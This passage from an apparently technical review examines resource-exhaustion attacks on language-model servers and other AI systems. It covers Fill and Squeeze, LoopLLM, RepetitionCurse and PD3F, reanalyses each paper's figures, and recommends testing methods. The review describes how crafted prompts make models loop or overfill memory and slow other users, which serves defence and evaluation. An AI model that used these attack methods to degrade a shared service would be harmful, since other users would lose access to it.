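Reported energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. For Llama on ToolBench, it rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures cover one query, the 25 queries that ran at once, or all 261 queries in the test set. Dividing the energy by the number of tokens helps narrow this down.

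| If the figure covers | Energy per token with the original tool | Energy per token under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 78 J | 139 J |
| 25 queries | 3.1 J | 5.6 J |
| All 261 queries | 0.30 J | 0.53 J |

The figure of 3,159 watt-hours most plausibly covers 25 queries. It is very unlikely to be one query's share, because eight H200s draw at most 5,600 watts, or 224 watts for each of 25 queries, and at that rate one query would take 14 hours to use that much energy. As a total for the whole test set, it would be remarkably low, since Verma measured 0.88 joules per token for a model less than half as large, at a batch size of 16. If the figure does cover 25 queries, each attacked query used about 126 watt-hours, and quoting 3,159 watt-hours as the energy of one request would overstate it 25-fold.

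The energy factor doesn't depend on the unit, as long as the unit was the same with and without the attack. It was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the token factor. On ToolBench, Llama's energy rose 561-fold and its tokens 315-fold, which is consistent with long contexts using more energy per token. On the other test set, BFCL, Mistral Large's energy rose 535-fold and its tokens 658-fold. Its normal answers were so short that processing the prompt probably accounted for much of the baseline energy.

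The attack also raised peak KV cache occupancy from typically less than 1 percent to between 35 and 74 percent. For Llama on BFCL, it reached 66 percent. A rough calculation suggests that this required all 25 queries to be in the cache at the same time. Each token of this model needs about 0.33 megabytes of cache, so 25 conversations of 77,000 tokens would need about 630 gigabytes, or 64 percent of the roughly 990 gigabytes left on the eight GPUs after loading the model. A single attacked query would have filled less than 3 percent.

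To measure the effect on other work, Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed benign workload alongside the agents. Its throughput fell by 35 to 66 percent, or about half on average. For Llama on ToolBench, it fell from 3,594 tokens per second to 1,672. They attribute the drop to pressure on the cache and competition for the scheduler. The GPUs probably had to read the agents' long caches at every step, which left less time for the benign requests. The server probably didn't have to interrupt requests to free memory, since the cache was never full.

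This is good evidence that a group of attacked agents can slow other work on the same server. But the baseline load was very light, because the unattacked agents finished after a few hundred tokens. Twenty-five unattacked agents working on long tasks might have slowed the benign workload just as much. The experiment also doesn't show what effect one attacked agent among many ordinary ones would have, or how much longer individual users would wait.

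### Slower responses without longer outputs

The attacks described so far all add output tokens. RepetitionCurse instead delays the first token by dividing the work of prefill unevenly among GPUs. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the groups of parameters, or experts, that process each token. Operators often place the experts on different GPUs. Every GPU has to finish its part of a layer before the model can continue, so the busiest one determines how long the layer takes. Training encourages the router to spread the tokens of ordinary text evenly across the experts, but nearly all the tokens in the attack's inputs go to the same few experts.

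Consider Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. If each expert has its own GPU and the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the GPUs have to do 2,000 pieces of work. Spread evenly, that is 250 each. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs have to do 1,000 pieces each while six wait, and the layer takes four times as long. Huang and colleagues give a general formula for this upper bound:

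maximum slowdown = min(k, E) ÷ (k ÷ G)

Here k is the number of experts per token, E is the number of experts on each GPU and G is the number of GPUs. For Mixtral, this is 1 ÷ (2 ÷ 8) = 4.

The measured slowdowns were smaller. With eight GPUs and batches made up entirely of attack requests, Mixtral took 2.7 times as long in its expert layers and 2.5 times as long to produce the first token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the factors were 1.9 and 1.2, although the formula gives a maximum of 8. This model uses eight experts per token, and the attacker can't control which ones, so the eight are usually on several GPUs. The rest of prefill, such as attention, doesn't depend on the experts. When Huang and colleagues spread the same model over 32 GPUs, the two factors rose to 3.2 and 2.15.

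In batches that contained only attack requests, the attack raised time to first token (TTFT) by 20 to 148 percent on eight GPUs. Other users would notice this delay only as a longer wait in the queue. When half of each batch consisted of ordinary requests, TTFT rose by 7 to 65 percent, and the delay affected those requests directly. Huang and colleagues also calculated that the share of requests missing a latency target would rise from 1 percent to between 1.4 and 13.6 percent.

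They also tested eight models through commercial APIs, sending each one 100 attack prompts and 100 normal prompts of the same length. They limited output to one token, so longer answers could not have caused the delay. Average TTFT rose for every model. For Kimi-Linear it rose from 2.1 seconds to 14.6, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval was a 4.7-fold slowdown. In the laboratory, the same model had slowed by a factor of only 1.3 on eight GPUs and 1.6 on 32. The provider may have arranged its GPUs differently, but caching or changes in load could also have contributed to the larger slowdown. The API tests confirm that these prompts were slow to process, but not that uneven use of experts was the only reason.

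A tester who measured only output tokens or only time per output token would miss this attack. Huang and colleagues didn't measure energy, which could rise less than latency because waiting GPUs draw less power than busy ones. The laboratory tests also kept the experts in their default places, whereas some operators move them every ten minutes or so to balance the load. In a simulation, a better placement reduced the imbalance by 37 percent for one model on 16 GPUs, but it did little for models that use only one expert per token. Attack requests made up at least half of every batch tested, so the delay from a few such requests on a busy server remains unmeasured.

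## Testing whether an attack slows other users

A long answer slows the attacker's own request but doesn't necessarily delay other users, and published results on this differ widely. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that other users hardly noticed when up to three quarters of the requests were malicious. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, calculated that four GPUs would be overloaded if 5 percent of requests were malicious. Both results are plausible for the servers they describe.

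### Three runs with the same benign traffic

Suppose other users send a server 100 requests a minute. The tester runs the server three times:

| Run | Requests per minute |
|---|---|
| Benign only | 100 ordinary requests |
| Attack | The same 100, plus 5 attack requests |
| Extra benign | The same 100, plus 5 more ordinary requests |

The difference between the attack run and the benign run is the total effect of the attacker's traffic. The run with extra benign requests measures how much of that effect would also occur if the service gained a few customers. If P99 TTFT is 0.4 seconds in the benign run, 3.0 in the attack run and 0.5 with extra benign requests, nearly all the delay occurs because attack requests use more resources than benign ones. If it is instead 2.8 seconds with extra benign requests, the server was almost full, and a similar increase in ordinary traffic would have caused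 nearly as much delay.

The 100 ordinary requests should arrive at the same moments in every run, however slow the server becomes, and each should produce an answer of the same length every time. The attack requests should be in addition to these 100. Some tests instead keep the total number of requests constant by replacing ordinary requests with attack requests, which reduces the ordinary load and can hide the harm.

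The tester then calculates the latency and goodput figures from the 100 ordinary requests alone, and takes the queue and cache figures from the server:

| Measurement | What a change suggests |
|---|---|
| TTFT, mean and P99 | An increase usually means that requests are waiting in the queue |
| TPOT, mean and P99 | An increase means that each step takes longer or that the server is interrupting requests |
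| Goodput, the number of ordinary requests per minute that finish within a set time limit | A fall means that the service is doing less useful work |
| Queue length, counted separately from running requests | Steady growth means that work is arriving faster than the server can do it |
| KV cache occupancy and number of interruptions | A full cache points to memory as the cause |
| Recovery time, from the last attack request until latency is back to normal | A long recovery means that the harm outlasts the attack |

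Total throughput is a poor substitute for goodput. A server that generates thousands of tokens for an attacker may produce more tokens per second than usual while ordinary users get fewer answers.

None of the studies discussed below reports a run with extra benign requests in place of the attack requests, so their results can't separate the effect of resource-heavy requests from the effect of more requests.

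### A server that hardly slowed down

In their first test, Wang, Fan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They served it with vLLM, which uses continuous batching. They kept sixteen requests in progress at a time and varied how many came from LoopLLM, the attack that gets a model stuck repeating itself.

When 50 to 75 percent of requests were malicious, other users' TTFT stayed about the same and their total latency rose slightly. The paper gives the increase as 3 to 5.7 percent but also as a rise from 7 seconds to 8, which would be 14 percent. Rounding may explain the difference, since a rise from 7.3 seconds to 7.7 would fit both descriptions.

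This resilience comes mostly from continuous batching. Even if attack requests occupy 12 of the 16 places in the batch, short requests can still run one after another in the other 4.

But this test could not have shown a queue, because the batch had room for 16 requests and there were never more than 16. Raising the malicious share to 75 percent also cut the number of ordinary requests from 16 to 4. On a public service, the 12 attack requests would be added to the 16 ordinary ones.

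Other users' time per output token (TPOT) rose during the attack. The researchers timed individual GPU operations and found that attention took longer, while operations that don't depend on the length of the text took the same time. The GPU spends the extra time reading the attack requests' large KV caches, which slightly delays everyone's next token.

The cache was probably never close to full. With vLLM using 90 percent of the card's memory, Qwen3-8B leaves space for roughly 180,000 tokens, so 16 requests would each need more than 11,000 tokens to fill it. In another of the paper's tests, also with 16 requests at a time, the cache was at most 9 percent full.

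### What happens when memory runs out

Suppose 20 attack requests have reached 8,000 tokens each and 30 ordinary requests have reached 500 each. Together they occupy 175,000 of the 180,000 tokens that fit in memory, and other users notice only that text appears more slowly. One more attack request of 8,000 tokens would raise memory use by less than 5 percent, but it wouldn't fit, so the server would have to make a user wait.

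By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue doesn't fit in memory, all the requests behind it wait, including short ones that would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

Running requests also use more memory as they generate tokens, so memory can run out before an answer is finished. vLLM then evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. Recent versions later recompute the request's cache, while older ones reloaded it from main memory. Long attack requests tend to have been running for a while, so the evicted request may well belong to another user.

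Many servers split long prompts into pieces, which stops one long prompt from holding up everyone's next token. An attack can still slow other users, because the prompt eventually takes up just as much memory.

The paper's main experiment did reach this threshold. Ordinary requests arrived at random times regardless of how busy the server was, and the attacks came in addition. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

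| Attack | Mean TTFT | P99 TTFT | Mean TPOT | Evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms | 0 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 11.9 s | 80 ms | 538 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58.1 s | 114 ms | 1,104 |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain requests | 11.05 s | 400 s | 194 ms | 618 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 409 s | 182 ms | 524 |

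Engorgio slowed other users' text but didn't delay its start. The wait fell from 0.15 to 0.12 seconds, which is presumably noise. The attacker paid $1.18 for 4,613 Engorgio requests and $0.80 for 295 LoopLLM requests, so each LoopLLM request cost about ten times as much. Since the price depends on tokens, LoopLLM's requests must have been much longer and taken up much more memory, which may explain why Engorgio didn't cause a delay. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

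LoopLLM's mean TTFT of 1.80 seconds doesn't describe what most people experienced. The mean would be about the same if 3 percent of requests waited 58 seconds and the rest started as usual. Long waits can also fail to show up in the P99. LoopLLM produced a mean TTFT of 1.07 seconds on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but a P99 of only 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1 percent of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average. A test should therefore also report the longest wait or the share of requests that waited longer than a fixed limit.

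Fill and Squeeze, the paper's own attack, targets the server's scheduler rather than only trying to lengthen individual answers. Its effects varied widely between models. It raised mean TTFT from 0.13 to around 100 seconds on Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.08 to between 5 and 16 seconds on the DeepSeek model.

According to the abstract, Fill and Squeeze slows TTFT by 20 to 280 times as much as existing attacks. That range fits the comparisons with LoopLLM and Engorgio on Qwen3-8B, but ExtendAttack did far more damage on the other two models. On its own, it raised mean TTFT to 10.55 seconds on Gemma and 13.29 seconds on the DeepSeek model, so the strongest version of Fill and Squeeze was only 10 times as harmful as ExtendAttack on Gemma and 1.2 times as harmful on the DeepSeek model. The paper also describes earlier attacks as largely ineffective against modern servers. Its first test and the Engorgio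 results support this, but the ExtendAttack and LoopLLM results show that an attack on output length can badly delay other users once it fills the memory.

Evictions are a sign that memory ran out, but their number doesn't measure how long users waited. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused 3,414 evictions and a mean time to first token (TTFT) of 3.46 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze with plain requests caused 1,367 evictions but a mean TTFT of 98 seconds.

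On Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested with a tighter length limit, none of the four attacks raised mean TTFT above its normal 0.14 seconds. Wang, Fan and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 8,192 tokens per request and the model's tendency to stop early. Llama 3.1 can handle about 128,000 tokens, so the limit presumably came from the test's settings, and an operator could set the same one. Mean TPOT still rose by as much as 78 percent, from 32 milliseconds to 58, although the paper calls this increase minimal. It would matter mainly to programs that wait for a complete answer.

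### Two attack requests a minute on two kinds of server

Miao and colleagues tested Chatter Attack on a server running a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in vLLM on one A800, a GPU similar to the A100. The server received 20 requests a minute. When 2 of the 20 were attack requests, time to first token (TTFT) rose to between 2 and 3 times its normal value.

A separate 50-minute test used a version of the attack that doesn't need the model's parameters. It had about the same request rate and attack share, and the paper gives exact averages:

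| | Benign traffic | With 10 percent attack traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TTFT | 22.4 ms | 40.1 ms |
| Speed of each answer | 78.8 tokens/s | 60.3 tokens/s |
| Requests running | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| KV cache in use | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The added TTFT is 18 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. The fall in speed matters more because it makes answers take about 30 percent longer on average. Both figures are averages over all requests, including the attacker's, so they don't directly show the effect on other users and could hide a few very long waits.

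There was probably no queue in the test by Miao and colleagues. They describe the extra requests as a backlog of pending requests, but they counted running requests, and more than 80 percent of the cache was free.

The number of running requests follows from a basic result in queueing theory, Little's law:

requests in progress = arrival rate × average time per request

The attack added about 15 requests in progress. Attack requests arrived at 2 a minute, so each must have lasted about 7.5 minutes. At 60 tokens per second, a request of that length generates 27,000 tokens. This is more than the limit of 16,384 in the paper's other tests, so the server probably had a higher limit in this one. The same calculation fits a run with a limit of 8,192 tokens. An answer of that length would take about 115 seconds, so about 4 attack requests should be in progress at a time, and the total number in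 progress fell to 6.2.

One result casts doubt on how repeatable these runs are. When the server stopped suspicious requests early, the number of running requests rose to 26 and cache use rose to 43.8 percent. Miao and colleagues suggest that later attack requests took up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at a fixed rate, so ending some early should have lowered both figures. If the results vary this much between runs, some of the 18-millisecond increase could be noise. So could the noticeable fluctuations in latency that the paper attributes to 1 percent attack traffic, which here is one attack request every five minutes.

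Two attack requests a minute did far more harm in tests by Ni and colleagues, whose attack alters an image and the accompanying text so that a model writes a long description. Four RTX 3090 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, took requests from one queue. The researchers had switched off continuous batching, so each GPU finished one request before starting the next. Ordinary requests alone kept the GPUs busy 80 percent of the time, and the attack requests added to that load.

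For pictures from a standard collection called MS COCO, an ordinary request took Qwen2.5-VL 4.6 seconds on average and an attack request took 24.0. For BLIP-2, an older model that writes very short captions, the times were 0.42 and 19.6 seconds. These figures are enough to estimate when the server becomes overloaded:

utilisation = ordinary utilisation × (1 + r × d)

Utilisation is the share of time that the GPUs are busy, r is the number of attack requests per ordinary request, and d is the duration of an attack request divided by that of an ordinary one. If ordinary requests account for 80 percent utilisation, attack requests raise it to 100 percent when r × d is 0.25. For Qwen2.5-VL, d is 5.2, so r is 0.048 and attack requests make up 4.6 percent of the traffic. For BLIP-2, they make up 0.53 percent. These shares fall within the paper's ranges of 4 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.5 to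 0.75 percent for BLIP-2. Ni and colleagues also derived their ranges from calculated utilisation, not from observing a queue grow.

The thresholds depend heavily on the choice of 80 percent. The same formula gives these attack shares for other loads:

| Ordinary utilisation | Share that overloads Qwen2.5-VL | Share that overloads BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 0.53% |
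| 95% | 1.0% | 0.11% |

An attack can slow other users before it overloads the server. At the highest attack share the servers could sustain, ordinary users' P95 response time was 1.9 times its normal value on Qwen2.5-VL and 56 times on BLIP-2. The difference makes sense because a caption that normally takes 0.4 seconds can wait behind a request that takes 20 seconds.

When attacks made up 5 percent of requests to Qwen2.5-VL, or 2.2 a minute, the calculated utilisation was 104 percent and the P95 response time was 43 times normal. An overloaded queue keeps growing, so a longer test would have produced a larger slowdown. Limiting how often each account could send requests blocked only 9 percent of the attack requests, which lowered utilisation to 101 percent and the P95 response time to 13 times normal.

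The attack requests on the A800 lasted about 19 times as long as those on the RTX 3090s and arrived at nearly the same rate, yet they slowed each answer by only about a quarter. If each GPU could process only one request at a time, the attack requests would have kept 15 GPUs busy. With continuous batching, one GPU ran all of them and still served other users.

### Why the same added work hurts more on a busy server

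A simpler server shows how much depends on the load. It handles one request at a time, and requests arrive at random. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a request starts:

mean wait = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing time, and u is utilisation. Suppose ordinary requests take 1 second on average and vary enough that E[S²] is 2. At 50 percent utilisation, λ is 0.5 and the mean wait is 0.5 × 2 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1 second.

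Adding 40 seconds of work in every 1,000 seconds uses another 4 percent of the server's capacity. This work can come as 40 more ordinary requests or as a single attack request that takes 40 seconds.

| Utilisation before and after | Mean wait before | After adding 40 ordinary requests | After adding one 40-second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 54% | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 2.8 s |
| 80%, 84% | 4.0 s | 5.3 s | 10 s |
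| 95%, 99% | 19 s | 99 s | 175 s |

The 40 ordinary requests add 0.2 seconds to the average wait when the server is at 50 percent utilisation, and 80 seconds when it is at 95 percent. At 95 percent, the server has only 5 percent of its time free to catch up after a busy moment, and the extra work uses four fifths of that.

A single long request delays other users more than the same amount of work split into short requests, because everyone who arrives while it runs has to wait for it to finish. Continuous batching removes most of this extra delay but doesn't add capacity, so delays still rise steeply as the server approaches its limit.

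The waits in the table are long-run averages. Near full utilisation, a queue can take hours to reach its average length, so a ten-minute test would understate the harm.

Recovery also depends on spare capacity. Suppose an attack adds demand equal to 10 percent of a server's capacity for 10 minutes. A server at 80 percent utilisation can absorb it without a lasting backlog. For a server at 95 percent, demand rises to 105 percent of capacity, and 30 seconds of unfinished work accumulate. After the attack stops, the server has only 5 percent of its time to clear that work, which takes 10 minutes. At 99 percent, the backlog would be 54 seconds and clearing it would take an hour and a half.

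### How load, hardware and scheduling explain the disagreement

Gu and colleagues argue that the amplification factor alone can't show whether an attack will disrupt a service. The outcome also depends on spare capacity, on whether delays accumulate in a queue, and on which resources users share. The tests above differ in all three.

The small delay on the A800 and the long waits on the L40S don't contradict each other, because only the L40S ran out of memory. The A800's cache had space for about a million tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model, since the card has more memory than an L40S and the model stores less data per token than Qwen3-8B. Chatter Attack filled 17 percent of that space, or about 170,000 tokens, which would have nearly filled the cache of the L40S running Qwen3-8B. Miao and colleagues also tried larger attack shares, up to 100 percent, and report that attack requests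 then occupied the cache and kept new requests from being processed efficiently.

Adding GPUs that share one copy of the model raises the memory threshold more than proportionally, because the parameters take up space only once. For Qwen3-8B, eight L40S GPUs have about 12 times the cache space of one. When Wang, Fan and colleagues ran Fill and Squeeze against a server with eight GPUs, the attack had little effect on other users until there were more than about 80 of them. Beyond that, ordinary traffic used up the spare memory and delays grew.

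The same researchers also ran the attack with traffic that followed the daily pattern of a real service, with half of the requests malicious. Mean TTFT was 136 milliseconds at the quietest hour (about 14 conversations) and 210 milliseconds at the busiest (115 conversations). They attribute the increase to ordinary traffic making the attack easier, and the attacker's cost did fall from $3.38 to $2.17. But they don't report TTFT at each hour without the attack, so some of the increase may have come from the server simply being busier. Even 210 milliseconds is barely noticeable. The busiest hour had only about two conversations a minute, which may explain why the delays were so much shorter than the 11 to 36 seconds in the main experiment.

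The measured delay also depends on what other users send. On Qwen3-8B, Fill and Squeeze with plain requests raised mean TTFT to 11.05 seconds when other users sent short instructions, but only to 2.57 seconds when they had long conversations. Mean TPOT was instead higher for the conversations, at 254 milliseconds compared with 194 for the short instructions. A test whose benign traffic differs from the service's real traffic could therefore overstate one delay and understate the other.

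To test whether an attack would slow other users, an operator should repeat all three runs at several loads, such as 50, 80 and 95 percent of the highest rate at which the server still meets its latency limits. The request mix, length limit and scheduling settings should match the real service. The operator should also report the cache size in tokens and its peak occupancy with each result, because an attack that fills 20 percent of the cache in a test with little other traffic could exhaust it when ordinary requests already occupy 85 percent.

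## Deciding whether a measured increase is real harm

A careful test can show that an attack makes a model run ten times as long without showing whether anyone is worse off. That depends on the rest of the system, including the model's usual share of the total time, how long people can wait and what happens when an answer is late.

### From one slow stage to a slow service

Many services run a language model as one of several stages. An assistant might search a document collection, generate an answer and check it before showing it to the user. Gu and colleagues give a formula for how much the whole service slows down when an attack slows one stage.

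Let T be the normal total time and f the share of it that the attacked stage takes. The stage normally takes f × T, and the other stages take (1 − f) × T. If the attack makes the stage take A times as long, the new total is

(1 − f) × T + A × f × T = T × (1 + f × (A − 1)).

The whole service therefore slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1).

Suppose an answer normally takes 5 seconds, of which generation takes 2, so generation's share of the time, f, is 0.4. An attack that makes generation take 10 times as long raises the total to 20 + 3 = 23 seconds. The slowdown is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6.

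If the service has a deadline D, the attack causes a late answer only when

A > 1 + (D ÷ T − 1) ÷ f.

With a deadline of 25 seconds, five times the normal latency, the threshold is 1 + 4 ÷ 0.4 = 11, so the tenfold slowdown in generation leaves 2 seconds to spare. If generation normally took 80 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, the threshold would be 6 and the same attack would make the response miss the deadline.

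An attack can slow one stage far more than it slows the whole system. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, slowed the stage that tracks objects from frame to frame by an average factor of 454, but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28. According to the formula, tracking normally took about 6 percent of the total time.

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another, that the attack changes only one of them, and that no queue or timeout intervenes. These assumptions often fail in language model services:

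- Stages can run at the same time. If a 1-second safety check runs alongside 4 seconds of generation, the check can become four times slower without delaying the answer.
- A longer answer can give later stages more work. A filter that reads the whole answer will also take longer, so the formula understates the delay.
- On a busy server, longer requests lengthen the queue, which again makes the real delay larger than the formula predicts.
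- A timeout ends the request early, so the predicted delay never happens but the user gets no answer.

An attacker may also be able to change which stages run. AESOP attacks systems in which one model's output determines which other models are used. Steering inputs onto the path that requires the most computation increased total computation by a factor of 2,407, compared with 117 when attacking only the most vulnerable model.

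### Six conditions for harm

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slower model causes a service to fail. Most of their evidence comes from computer vision, but each condition has a counterpart in language model services.

- Share of the critical path. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines when the answer is ready. Generation takes up most of it in a simple chatbot, so a longer answer delays the user almost in full. A coding agent that spends most of its time waiting for software tests would slow down much less.
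- Headroom. An attack cannot lengthen an answer beyond the output limit. If answers normally have 500 tokens and the limit is 4,000, generation can slow by a factor of about 8. This is below the threshold of 11 in the example, so no attack on answer length alone could miss that deadline.
- Caps and timeouts. These stop a long request, but they can turn a late answer into an incomplete or missing one.
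- Accumulation. Some effects outlast the request that caused them. A chatbot that sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn has to process an overlong answer again each time the user writes something. A backlog in a server's queue also remains after the attack stops.
- Sharing. If requests share a server, the people who wait may not be the ones whose requests became longer.
- What the system does with a late result. A chat application can simply show the answer late. Other programs retry, which adds load, or switch to a smaller model, which may give a worse answer.

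Headroom also depends on how strong an attack the tester allows. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack on object tracking, which Gu and colleagues use as an example. With small changes to the image, the attack slowed the system by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 and caused no missed deadlines. Changes four times as large slowed it by a factor of up to 13.5 and made every frame miss its deadline. A claim based on the larger changes would be misleading if a real attacker could make only the smaller ones.

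GateDrain shows how a modest increase in load on a shared service can cause a larger increase in other users' latency. It targets image classifiers that handle easy images on a local device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, which increased the cloud load by a factor of 2.16 without adding requests. In simulations of a cloud service near capacity, other users' P99 latency rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived. An attack on a service that sends difficult questions to a larger language model could have a similar effect.

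The last condition can matter more than the delay. In driving simulations, vehicles crashed in about 95 percent of runs under SlowTrack, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its camera processing fell behind might have avoided many of those crashes, but its passengers would have been stranded.

### When an output limit cuts off the answer

An output limit directly limits the decode work of each request, but not prefill or the number of requests.

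Suppose each token takes 20 milliseconds and an attack always fills the output limit. Lowering the limit from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 cuts the longest generation time from 80 seconds to 20. But if 4 percent of ordinary answers need more than 1,000 tokens, those answers are now cut off even when there is no attack. Users attacked through a poisoned document still get an incomplete answer, after 20 seconds instead of 80. A tester who measured only latency would conclude that the new limit had removed three quarters of the harm, and would miss the incomplete answers.

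The tester should report the truncation rate, the share of answers cut off by the limit, alongside latency. They should measure it for ordinary requests under the old limit, ordinary requests under the new limit, and attacked requests. Most APIs return the reason an answer ended, so truncated answers are easy to count. The tester should report the rates of timeouts and refused requests in the same way.

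In a test of AESOP on a realistic system, the usual protections only changed the type of harm. Either throughput fell from 0.578 inputs per second to 0.006, about one input every three minutes, or the system discarded 96.7 percent of its data.

### EVADE and the object detectors

A published factor may also depend on test conditions that few real services share. The best evidence comes from a retest of attacks on object detectors. A detector often draws several overlapping boxes around the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS takes longer when there are more boxes, so the attacks alter an image to make the detector propose thousands of boxes around objects that don't exist.

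*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack is practical, and applies it to four published NMS attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO detection models, 3 image datasets and 3 defences. Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attack images.

The attacks did not produce the latency increases reported in their original papers. They also failed to transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model was in use. Two of the attacks use one pattern for every image, and these patterns stopped working when the dataset changed, even from one collection of driving scenes to another. However, the attacks still worked after a model was converted to another file format.

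The conclusion about hardware rests partly on calculation. The researchers timed NMS on each platform with artificial numbers of boxes, then compared the results with the largest number of boxes each model can pass on. On GPUs, NMS could not take long enough to reach time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On ordinary processors, YOLOv5 can pass on up to 25,000 boxes, enough for NMS to take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 can pass on only 8,000, which kept NMS under half a second.

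The evidence that defences work is weaker than it looks. Lowering the maximum number of detections per image from 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes returned under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, close to the normal 5. But the software applies this maximum after non-maximum suppression (NMS) has finished, so the lower count does not show that NMS ran any faster. A maximum of 10 would also discard real cars and pedestrians in a crowded street. Cleaning the images with a generative model brought the count back to normal for all four attacks on one detector. JPEG compression mostly worked, but left 55 boxes in one case and 64 in another.

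Monteuuis and colleagues call the attacks "just fantasy" in their current form, which is too strong for a system that runs YOLOv5's NMS on an ordinary processor. Their study also covered only one family of detectors. Still, it is good evidence that a published factor is specific to the combination of attack, model and settings tested. The original papers allowed up to 30,000 detections per image, much as some language model tests set an output limit far above what the task needs.

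EVADE did not test language models, but the same caution seems to apply to them, because Engorgio performed poorly when Liu and colleagues retested it without access to the target's parameters. An operator should repeat an attack on the service's own model and settings before accepting the reported increase.

### PD3F and the cost of a defence

Judging whether an increase is real harm also requires considering the defences a service already uses and the burden they place on ordinary users. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that combines request scheduling with early stopping.

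PD3F records five quantities for each completed request: running time, peak GPU memory, peak GPU utilisation, input length and output length. It compares them with the values for past benign requests and adjusts a reputation score for the user. Users with low scores wait longer in the queue and get a lower length limit:

user's limit = minimum + (score ÷ starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average output length. If ordinary answers average 200 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user with half the starting score gets a limit of about 2,250 tokens. Past that limit, the software makes the end-of-sequence token increasingly likely. New users start with the full limit, so an attacker with many accounts could probably send at least one long request from each.

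The tests used six models on H100 GPUs, with ten ordinary users who sent five requests each. In the best case, PD3F raised the number of ordinary requests completed per minute by nearly 500 percent compared with serving requests in order of arrival. It also cut total processing time by about half. Both the scheduler and early stopping contributed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under one attack, replacing the scheduler with a simple rotation between users lowered the rate from 1.71 ordinary requests per minute to 0.82. Switching off early stopping raised the total time from 5,468 seconds to 12,776.

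The researchers had the server handle only one request at a time to maximise the defence's effect, so every long request blocked all the others. Continuous batching already removes much of that delay, so PD3F would probably help less on a modern server. Even without an attack, PD3F increased the time the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed for the ordinary requests from 4,750 to 7,916 seconds, although the differences were much smaller for the other models.

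The paper's conclusion states that PD3F identifies attacks without false positives, but an appendix table shows some. For one model, 6.6 percent of the requests PD3F flagged as attacks were benign. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of benign requests a detector flags. The published totals imply 50 benign requests and 10 attacks. If the detection test used the same mix, PD3F flagged about 1.4 percent of the benign requests.

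PD3F's false positive rate of about 1.4 percent would be a serious problem on a real service, where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests were attacks and PD3F caught them all, it would also flag about 1,400 benign requests, so 93 percent of its alarms would be false.

Even this estimate may be too low, because the test contained no benign requests for long answers. The benign questions were mostly school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, so the detector mainly had to tell short answers from very long ones. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the PD3F paper, warn in their 2026 survey that the method may misclassify legitimate heavy requests such as long code generation.

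Defences that don't try to recognise attacks avoid false alarms but still affect ordinary users. Against GateDrain combined with a flood of fake accounts, a limit on total requests sent to the cloud cut other users' P99 latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But with the limit in place, 52.1 percent of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in were refused, up from 2.8 percent.

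### Two proposed reporting standards

Gu and colleagues propose that every study report five things:

1. The attacker's access, knowledge and budget.
2. A count of the work done, such as decode steps, alongside any measured time.
3. The benign baseline.
4. The effect on the whole system, such as missed deadlines or lost capacity.
5. Whether the researchers tested the attack against existing limits and monitors.

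In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead proposed measuring at three levels. They recommend output length and latency for the model, GPU utilisation and memory use for the hardware, and throughput for the application. The list does not include energy. They advise reporting at least one metric from each level where possible.

Each metric has a use and a weakness:

| Metric | Case for it | Case against it |
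|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Easy to count, and often what the customer pays for | Misses attacks that slow the model without lengthening its output |
| Latency | Close to what users experience | Changes with hardware and load |
| GPU utilisation | Shows whether the GPU has idle time left | A busy GPU can draw very different amounts of power |
| Memory use | Warns that the server may soon delay or interrupt requests | Serving software often reserves memory in advance, so cache occupancy is more informative |
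| Throughput | Measures the capacity of the whole service | Counts the attacker's requests too, unless the tester reports goodput |
| Energy | Necessary for claims about electricity or battery life | Outsiders can't measure it on a closed service |
| Missed deadlines or failed tasks | Closest to actual harm | Applies to one deployment and may need many runs |

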